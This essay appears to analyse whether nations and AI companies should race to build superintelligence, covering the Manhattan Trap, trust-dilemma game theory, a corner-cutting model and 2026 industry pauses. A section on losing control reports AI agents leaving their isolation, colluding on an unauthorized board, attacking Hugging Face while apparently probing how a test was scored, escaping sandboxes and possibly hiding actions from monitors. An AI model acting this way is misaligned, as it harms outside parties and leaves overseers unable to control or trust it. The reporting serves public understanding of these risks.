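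Advocates can reply that a short lead may be enough. Aschenbrenner thinks that if AI does most of the research, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it, and that the leader could then shut down an enemy's armed forces by hacking. But to keep this advantage, the leader would have to use those months to stop everyone else from building or stealing the same AI. If it succeeded, the race would end in concentrated control rather than wide access. The reply therefore does not defend racing in a world of wide access, and it faces the objections to concentrated control.

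A better reply is that being first lets a country give its defenders a head start. When Anthropic had the best hacking model in April 2026, it gave the model to selected defenders and kept it from the public. If the first model that good had been open-weight, attackers would have had it the same day as defenders. A country that cares about defense therefore has some reason to want its own developers ahead.

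Racing may not make the head start longer. Suppose other developers are six months behind, and the race makes everyone work twice as fast. The followers would then reach the leader's current level in three months, so defenders would have half as long to prepare. Racing gives defenders more time only if it speeds up the leader more than the followers, which is hard to do when the followers learn from the leader's products.

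Aschenbrenner also expects the leader to set rules for everyone else. In his account of nuclear history, the United States helped other countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and in exchange they accepted limits on its spread, an arrangement backed by American military power. A leader in AI could offer its best models on similar terms. But the offer would be attractive only while other countries could not get anything as good elsewhere. If a free model caught up after six months, a government could break the agreement without losing much.

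Finally, falling behind may be dangerous even if nobody can stay ahead for long. A country whose enemy had much better hacking AI for six months could lose a war in that time. This is a strong reason to stay close to the leader, but a country can stay close without being first. Following is also usually cheaper than leading, so a country that accepted a close second place could spend the savings on protecting its power stations and hospitals.

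### The Manhattan Trap

If control stays concentrated, the winner does gain something lasting. Katzke and Futerman aim their objection, which they call the Manhattan Trap after the project that built the atomic bomb, at this case. They again grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They also accept a second assumption behind the argument for racing, that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. But they argue that if both assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous even for the leading country.

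The most immediate danger is war. A government that expects to be at a rival's mercy once the rival has superintelligence must act before then. It could attack data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. The rival might retaliate with its full nuclear arsenal, but it might hold back because it would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

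Suppose the rival thinks that if it does nothing, there is a 60% chance the leader will dominate it. It thinks an attack has a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war and, if there is no such war, a 70% chance of stopping the project. If it attacks, it faces a 20% chance of nuclear war and a further 14% chance of being dominated anyway (80% × 30% × 60%). The total is about 34%, compared with 60% if it does nothing, so a government that considers the two outcomes equally bad would attack.

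Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a country could race without a serious risk of this kind. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing either, and nobody would need to beat them. The country might hide its progress, but other governments can observe the electricity and equipment that such a large project needs. Or its rivals might hold back because they thought they could win. In that case the race would have to be close, and the leader would not have the spare months that Aschenbrenner wants it to spend on safety.

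Better security does not solve the leader's problem. Rivals keep up if spies can steal the technology, and they have a stronger reason to attack if spies can't. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, making a single attack more damaging.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the same assumptions hold, the risk of losing control of the AI is higher, because the rapid leap that gives a country a decisive advantage would leave researchers little time for safety work. And if AI that could defeat any army escaped control, the army of the country that built it could not stop it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely such a loss of control is.

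Even if a country that raced to protect democracy won, and its AI obeyed its operators, the operators could use the AI to seize power and end democracy at home. Racing makes this danger worse because the country would develop the AI quickly, in secret, and without asking the public how to govern it.

Katzke and Futerman call war, loss of control and tyranny at home successive barriers, since a country that avoids one still has to get past the others. A country with an 80% chance of getting past each would have only a 51% chance of getting past all three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the dangers do not end when somebody builds AGI. A later, more powerful version might be unsafe even if the first was safe, or a government might prevent misuse for years and then fail. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 39% over fifty years. These continuing dangers would also apply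 to AGI developed slowly, but people would have had longer to prepare.

### Does it matter who wins?

Advocates of racing can accept all three dangers and still argue that somebody will probably build superintelligence, so it should be a democracy. Dario Amodei makes a version of this argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As Katzke and Futerman report, he calls for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and describes the hoped-for result as an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

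The argument for racing can hold even if winning creates a risk of tyranny at home. An American government with superintelligence might become a dictatorship, but China is already authoritarian. If the chance of permanent tyranny were 30% after an American victory and 90% after a Chinese one, who won would still matter a great deal. A coalition might reduce the 30% if its members controlled the AI together and could stop one another from misusing it.

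But advocates also have to count the danger that racing adds. Suppose the United States has a 50% chance of getting ahead of China without racing, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both countries. Racing raises these chances to 70% and 25%. Let an American victory be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. The table shows how the choice depends on the value of a Chinese victory.

| Value of a Chinese victory | Expected value without racing | Expected value with racing |
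|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as the catastrophe) | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 (half as good as an American victory) | 0.68 | 0.64 |

With these invented figures, racing is worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be less than a third as good as an American one. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about racing.

People had the same disagreement about nuclear weapons. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials who reason this way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be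 better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of humanity. It is enough for advocates of racing if Chinese rule would be permanent and nearly as bad as extinction, and Aschenbrenner does think it could be permanent.

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work even if an American victory were much better. He seems to assume that the United States could build superintelligence without provoking an attack. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules, or disarm and overthrow its government without causing unacceptable harm. He also assumes that the American government would want safety rules. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence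 would do what people intend. Another administration might be more careful, but nobody can ensure that superintelligence arrives while a careful one is in office.

Amodei's coalition has a further problem. Katzke and Futerman point out that when Americans openly call for lasting military superiority, they give China and Russia a clear reason to fear an American project. The more convincingly advocates promise a decisive victory, the more reason rivals have to prevent it.

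### Would rivals really attack?

Rendall and colleagues are not sure that cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI program. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and the researchers find it hard to imagine either one going to war to prevent the other from doing something that looks harmless. In the example above, suppose the rival thinks that an attack has a 50% chance of starting a nuclear war and, if it doesn't, only a 20% chance of stopping the project. The rival would then face a 74% chance of nuclear war or domination if it attacked, compared with 60% if it waited, so it would wait.

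A rival may also fail to see what is at stake, because superintelligence does not exist yet and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Katzke and Futerman would answer that a government that dismisses superintelligence has no reason to race for it. But a government can also take the idea only partly seriously. China's leaders, for example, might think advanced AI worth spending hundreds of billions of dollars on but not worth a nuclear war. The United States would then face a real competitor that was unlikely to attack, a possibility that Katzke and Futerman's list of three exceptions omits.

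Their warning becomes more convincing as superintelligence gets closer. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a rival would be especially likely to take such a risk if it saw the leader's AI going through an intelligence explosion. By then, a government that had taken the idea half seriously would probably take it very seriously. A war could also start without a deliberate plan to destroy a data center. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and its status already causes tension between China and the United States. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might enter a war thinking it was ahead.

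Simulations give some support to the fear of war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the players who were behind regularly started direct military conflicts. But these players did not risk their own cities, so real leaders might be more cautious.

### Holding back alone

Advocates can also reply that if one country stops, its rivals may carry on. Katzke and Futerman give a supporting example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States does not build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, and the United States considers any Chinese superintelligence as bad as loss of control. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%, even though it would be risking all of humanity.

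The example leaves out two of the three dangers in the Manhattan Trap. If a pre-emptive attack and tyranny at home each carry a 10% risk as well, and the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 27%. The United States would then be safer holding back, but a government that thought China 50% likely to build superintelligence would still go ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a similar objection. If the other side is racing anyway, most of the danger already exists, so joining the race might add only a little to it while greatly reducing the chance that the rival wins. They reply that no opponent is certain to race, and that a country that holds back makes its opponents less likely to race. They take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that would race no matter what. Their conclusion is therefore limited, because it depends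 on how the rival is likely to behave and how much the country's own choice affects that behavior.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

If the AI race were a prisoner's dilemma, a rival's plans would not matter, because racing would be better whatever the rival did. The 2026 forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues against treating the race this way, and quotes advocates of racing such as Aschenbrenner and Hunter Ash. According to the post, they argue that everyone would like to stop but nobody can, because if one side does not build AGI, somebody worse will.

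The Manhattan Trap changes the payoffs. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to each side. A side that races alone gets only 2, because it might provoke an attack, lose control of its AI or end up under a dictator. Each side gets 1 if both race, and a side that holds back while the other races gets 0.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
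| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does best by making the same choice as B. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. This is a trust dilemma, and it has two stable outcomes. Either both sides hold back or both race, and in each case neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

A therefore has to guess what B will do. Let *q* be the chance that B races. A's expected payoff is 3(1 − *q*) if it holds back and 2(1 − *q*) + *q* = 2 − *q* if it races. Holding back is better when 3 − 3*q* > 2 − *q*, that is, when *q* is less than one half.

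The threshold depends on two differences. Let *g* be how much better joint restraint is for A than racing alone, and let *l* be how much worse it is for A to hold back alone than for both to race. Then A should hold back if

*q* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

In the example, *g* and *l* are both 1. If holding back alone were a disaster worth −9 instead of 0, *l* would be 10, and A should hold back only if the chance that B races were below about 9%. So someone terrified of losing can agree that the contest is a trust dilemma and still want to race.

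Katzke and Futerman use much more favorable numbers. They give each side 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race. They conclude that countries could cooperate without being very sure of each other. They also say their analysis holds even if both sides prefer joint restraint only mildly. With such a mild preference, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but the countries would need to trust each other much more. If joint restraint were worth 2.1 instead of 10, a country should race if it saw even a 10% chance that its rival would.

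Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma more gradually. They start with the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to advocates of racing and revise it after each part of their argument.

| Reason for the revision | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | When holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (advocates' view) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| A race is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
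| Winning may not give a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never, but it is equally good if the rival is certain to hold back |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the dangers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | When the rival is less than 67% likely to race |

They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the second revision. That is strictly correct, because racing is no longer always better. But it is still never worse, so a government with the slightest doubt about its rival would race. Only the final revision, which raises the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, produces a trust dilemma. On their own figures, then, the dangers of racing and the doubts about the prize don't produce one unless cooperation is also worth a great deal.

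But they may have conceded too much. They count the dangers of a race only when both sides race, although loss of control and tyranny at home also threaten a country that races alone. If those dangers lower its payoff in the third row from 3 to 2, the payoffs form the trust dilemma from the start of this discussion, even without extra benefits from cooperation.

The race could also be a game other than the prisoner's dilemma or the trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If a race between two countries made extinction likely enough, racing together could be worse for each than holding back alone. A country that also preferred joint restraint to racing alone should then hold back whatever its rival did. But if each country still liked racing alone best, the game would be "chicken", in which each side wants to race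 only if the other holds back. Each might then try to look reckless to scare the other into stopping.

Researchers at RAND have used different models too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, later adds risks such as misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what people intend, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. The label matters less than the judgments behind it, above all how much one side would gain by racing alone.

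If the contest is a trust dilemma, an arms race is avoidable but can still happen, because two governments that each expect the other to race will both race. So even if the contest is not a prisoner's dilemma, racing may still be wise, depending on how likely the rival is to race.

### Can both objections be right?

According to the objection from wide access, the winner's lead would be too short to be worth much. The Manhattan Trap requires the lead to be decisive, and the same lead can't be both. If China will have the same AI within six months, and the United States could not defeat China in that time, China has no good reason to risk a nuclear war to stop the American project.

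Critics who do not know how long a lead would last can still use both objections, since racing might be unwise in either case. But they cannot add the two harms together, because only one of the cases will occur. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the lead will be decisive, and that racing does 10 units of net harm if it is and 2 if it is not. The expected harm is 5.2 units (40% of 10 plus 60% of 2), not 12. If racing instead does 2 units of net good when the lead is brief, perhaps because defenders get their head start, the expected harm falls to 2.8. Critics therefore need to be right about only one case, provided that it is reasonably likely and racing does enough harm in it.

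Some of the dangers can also occur together. China might attack because it expected a decisive American lead, even if the technology would have leaked within months. Neither tyranny at home nor loss of control requires a lead over foreign governments. The contradiction is therefore only between the claim that the lead will be brief and the claim that the winner will dominate the world.

Advocates of racing face a similar test. They need an American lead that lasts long enough to allow extra safety work, so American labs have to be secure. They also need China to fear losing enough to race, but not enough to attack. Both conditions could hold at once, especially if China's leaders take superintelligence only half seriously. But the advocates would then be relying on China to keep underestimating a technology they themselves describe as decisive.

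### A lead that matters but does not dominate

The lead might also fall between these extremes. The leader could be months ahead, which would give it time to break into its rivals' networks or earn a great deal of money, but it couldn't overcome their nuclear weapons or stop them from catching up. This is probably the best guess if AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace.

In this middle case, there is plenty of competition but no point at which one side wins, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call it a race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman likewise say that the United States can seek a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. They also note that a country may benefit from AGI mainly by using it throughout its economy rather than by developing it first. A country that built AGI six months after its rival but used it in factories and hospitals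 two years sooner might well end up ahead.

A temporary lead justifies much less risk than a decisive one. A government might accept almost any danger to gain a month's lead if that month could determine who rules the world. Otherwise, the lead is worth only the advantages the country enjoys during that month. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a month's lead would be good. An extra 1% chance of catastrophe would then be worth accepting only if it gained the country more than ten months. Few shortcuts on safety would gain that much when the leaders are only months ahead.

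Technological superiority can also achieve less than people expect, because a country fighting for limited aims will not use everything it has. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, but the United States withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a policy that suits the middle case. They argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, rather than trying to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. It would do this by making the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient and by developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. A country that can withstand a rival's temporary lead loses less by holding back alone. In the trust dilemma above, if this preparation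 raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5, a country should hold back if its rival was less than 67% likely to race, up from 50%.

The middle case gives a country some reasons to hurry. An enemy with a six-month advantage could seize territory and keep it after the advantage had gone. If Taiwan expected an invasion next year, it would want better cyberdefenses and drones now, and its allies would have reason to help. But a country can need particular capabilities like these by a particular date without having to put being first to AGI ahead of everything else.

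A harder problem is that nobody can rule out a decisive lead in advance, so advocates can present racing as insurance. Even a 5% chance that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world might justify great sacrifices to avoid being second. But racing would provide this protection only if AI advanced fast enough to give one country a decisive advantage. In that case, rivals would also have the strongest reason to attack, researchers would have the least time to keep the AI under control, and the winner's own rulers would be the hardest to restrain. Racing might still be worthwhile against a rival that was almost certain to race anyway, but not if it was what made the rival race.

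## Does racing make the two dangers worse?

Developers in a race may test their models less, guard them less carefully or release them sooner because they fear coming second, and governments may allow things they would otherwise forbid. These changes could make mass harm or domination more likely no matter who wins, and could also raise the chance that nobody controls the winning AI.

Two companies can compete hard on price and quality while both refuse to release a model they consider unsafe. The worry is that fiercer competition will lead them to release such models anyway.

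### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

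A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is small, the teams are about equally capable, and the least careful one wins.

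In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But if it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

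*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

When two teams are fully hostile and μ equals 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. But neither team can raise its payoff by becoming more careful alone.

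The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, again with μ equal to 1.

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility and more teams both make disaster more likely here. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it has little chance of winning by skill. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead in capability divided by the level of hostility, *e*. With full hostility, a team 0.1 ahead is 10% safe, while one 0.8 ahead is 80%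 safe.

This partly supports Aschenbrenner's view that a close race is the most dangerous kind. But in the model, a team's lead comes from skill it already has. A team that gets ahead by taking fewer precautions has already accepted the extra danger its lead was supposed to prevent.

Adding teams can make disaster less likely. Suppose skill matters much more (μ = 5), hostility is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two teams to five then lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because the best of five teams is more likely to be strong enough to win without taking risks.

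Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Merging might well prevent accidents, but it would also concentrate control, as critics of a single Western project point out. The only bad outcomes in the model are a disaster and a rival's success, so it leaves out what the winner might do to people who were not in the race.

The model also assumes that precautions slow a team down, so it can't be evidence that they do. In the forum discussion *ai arms race*, readers suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that teams may have their own reasons to be safe, such as the fact that an AI that ignores instructions is not much use to customers. Real developers can also copy or steal from each other, make agreements, and become more careful after a near miss. The model does not cover hostility above 1, which would describe people who prefer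 a disaster to a rival's victory. Its percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations but not for predicting how likely a disaster is.

### How racing could widen access

Racing worsens the two dangers most directly through weak security. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (getting it to do what people intend) and the security of its parameters. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had moved sensitive models to isolated computers and dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

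So a leading developer had been working with security it considered inadequate for its next model. That doesn't prove competition was the reason, since companies without rivals neglect security too. But Anthropic warned investors in October that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. This is some evidence that competition discourages security work, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen a leading model as a result.

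Racing may also encourage developers to publish their models. A company in fifth place can't charge much for a model that is slightly worse than the leader's, so it loses little by giving the model away. It may also gain users and force the leader to lower its prices. This fits with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed ones by months. But developers also publish models because they believe in openness or their governments encourage it, so this explanation is mostly conjecture.

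Finally, competing companies want more customers, some of whom may use the model's answers to train a copy. A company in a hurry also has less time to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Companies can resist this pressure, though. Tech Trenches reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June.

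### How racing could concentrate control

There is good evidence that competition makes companies secretive. In November 2026, the research organization METR published an analysis, based on internal data and interviews, of how fast Anthropic was developing AI. Anthropic removed many details before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

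His second reason is reasonable and agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams can be safer when they know less about each other. But secrecy also leaves the public dependent on a few people inside the company, and it would help those people if they wanted to misuse the AI.

A government takeover of AI development is only a possibility so far, though the congressional commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" shows that people in Washington have considered something like it. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI development lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The US government has loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race.

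The original Manhattan Project shows what a government takeover of AI could involve. Most members of Congress voted money for it without knowing what it was. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly on materials for nuclear weapons and strict control over information about them. A president who believed that national survival depended on AI could ask for similar powers over data centers and researchers.

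Emergency powers might go further still, for example by letting the government use AI to watch its critics in the name of protecting the project from spies. This is conjecture, but the political incentive is real. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's warnings about China to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats because they benefited from the response. The public would struggle to judge such warnings if most of the evidence were secret.

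Racing could make both dangers worse at different times. While companies compete for customers, they may release models too soon and neglect security. A frightened government may later take over the best projects and lock them down. That would make theft harder, but people would still have any models that had already been stolen or published.

### Losing control of the AI itself

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall et al., 2026) describes three dangers of racing. A country that races may be overtaken, it may provoke a war, or people may lose control of the AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The dilemma leaves out the third because it assumes that somebody will be in charge of the AI. Tristan Harris said that his own version makes this assumption.

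The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, in a post that September, also named loss of control as one of two ways AI could go very badly. The other was power concentrating in a single person or company. He didn't include mass harm by malicious users, which is part of the dilemma, and the dilemma doesn't include loss of control. A plan that avoids both dangers on either list could still fail because of the one that list omits.

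AI could get out of control without being hostile to people. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for good results, but they can't reward everything people care about, and a capable model may find an unintended way to earn the reward. They also can't easily tell why a model behaved well, because many different goals could produce the same good behavior in training and different behavior afterward. Recent models can often detect when they're being tested, which makes the tests less reliable.

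It is much less clear how likely this is to end in catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review from the same year, which concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

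Besides leaving less time for research on control, a race would draw money and people away from it and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on it. Having more developers also adds to the danger, even if all of them try to be careful. Suppose ten developers independently judge whether the same unsafe design is safe, and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%, compared with about 10% for two developers. This is an example of what philosophers call the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides for everyone.

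People could also lose control gradually, without any AI disobeying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to AI. If one bank or army lets AI decide in seconds what its rivals discuss for a week, the rivals may feel they have to do the same. Each handover might be sensible by itself, but eventually people might be unable to take those decisions back.

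A much smaller loss of control occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the outside world. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until July 20.

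The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can break rules together and cause harm outside the company before their developer notices, although these agents did not try to take over the world and people eventually stopped them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in the review that followed, OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

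It is less clear that racing caused any of this. A slower company might have tested its isolation more thoroughly, but it might also have made the same mistakes later with a more capable model.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic had once promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but it replaced that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader takes more care only if the second team is far behind, provided every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Anthropic's change is probably the clearest case of a developer explicitly making its caution depend on its rivals.

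Companies then slowed down several times anyway. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

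During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on October 1. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs to the weaknesses they had reported.

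OpenAI said this pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The pause lasted only 11 days, so the competitive harm can't have been overwhelming. The shelved model also soon had a successor. By the end of the autumn, OpenAI had released version 6.2 of Astra and Google a new Gemini model, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

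Anthropic's delay was longer, at least six weeks from November to January, and no incident forced it. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic therefore slowed down when its February policy apparently did not require it to. It also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and began moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

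Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. The post also notes that the company released new products on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading, and that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The essay may not have caused the rise, because an index was adding the stock that day. The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because it had told investors about the delay in October and a false statement to them would carry legal risks. That is probably right, but outsiders can't tell how much the delay set Anthropic back or whether the company met its own standard.

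The delay was also small compared with the speed of the work. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a year's progress at the old pace now takes six months, a six-week delay stretches that to seven and a half months, recovering only a quarter of the six months lost. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require international coordination.

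These pauses are evidence against the idea that the contest among companies is a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always a company's best choice, though they don't show whether racing is unwise. A company that slows down without a promise from its rivals either doesn't see the contest that way or expects some other benefit, such as avoiding a disaster or reassuring customers. However, the pauses lasted only days or weeks, and a company willing to accept those might still refuse one so long that it would lose its place among the leaders.

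### The case for competition

Competition can make AI safer too. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which companies that take safety seriously attract better staff and more customers, so their rivals copy them. On November 30, OpenAI published its own proposal for safety standards a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. The timing might be a coincidence, but it is consistent with companies competing to look responsible. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such a contest also speeds up the race, because a company has to build leading models to influence the others.

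That objection is serious, but it doesn't show that the safety practices are worthless. Some would spread without a race, since companies can publish their methods. Advocates of racing point out that others, such as ways of monitoring very capable agents, may be impossible to develop without having such agents to study. How much competition helps safety therefore depends on whether companies share what they learn, and they have good commercial reasons not to.

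Competition has clearer benefits for ordinary users. It has brought prices down, so small hospitals and volunteer programmers can afford AI that helps them find software flaws. It also lets people switch to another company if one treats them badly. OpenAI similarly argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power." OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound.

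The hardest argument for a careful developer to answer is that slowing down may let a careless one take the lead. Suppose a careful developer has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first and would then have a 5% chance of losing control of it. A careless rival has the other 40% chance of being first and would have a 25% chance of losing control. The overall risk of losing control is 13%. If the careful developer delays, its own risk falls to 2%, but its chance of being first falls to 40%, and the overall risk rises to nearly 16%.

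But a brief delay may not reduce the careful developer's chance of being first by that much. In this example, delaying still lowers the overall risk if that chance stays at 53% or more. The rival might also take extra precautions, either because it no longer felt so far behind or because customers began to demand them. If that cut the rival's own risk from 25% to 15%, the overall risk would be about 10%, lower than before the delay, even if the careful developer's chance of being first fell to 40%.

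## Could rivals hold each other back?

A country that decides not to race still has to worry about a rival that might. The case against racing is therefore much stronger if the two can agree to hold back, or if each can stop the other from winning.

### Is China racing?

Advocates of racing usually have China in mind. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first. At least in public, its leaders neither talk nor act as if that were their goal. The researchers quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge and concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

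Some of China's behavior fits this view. Chinese companies have published several of their best models, which a government that wanted sole control of advanced AI would be unlikely to allow. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to develop competing ones, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A government that put speed first would probably buy every good chip it could get, though it might hold back for fear of depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

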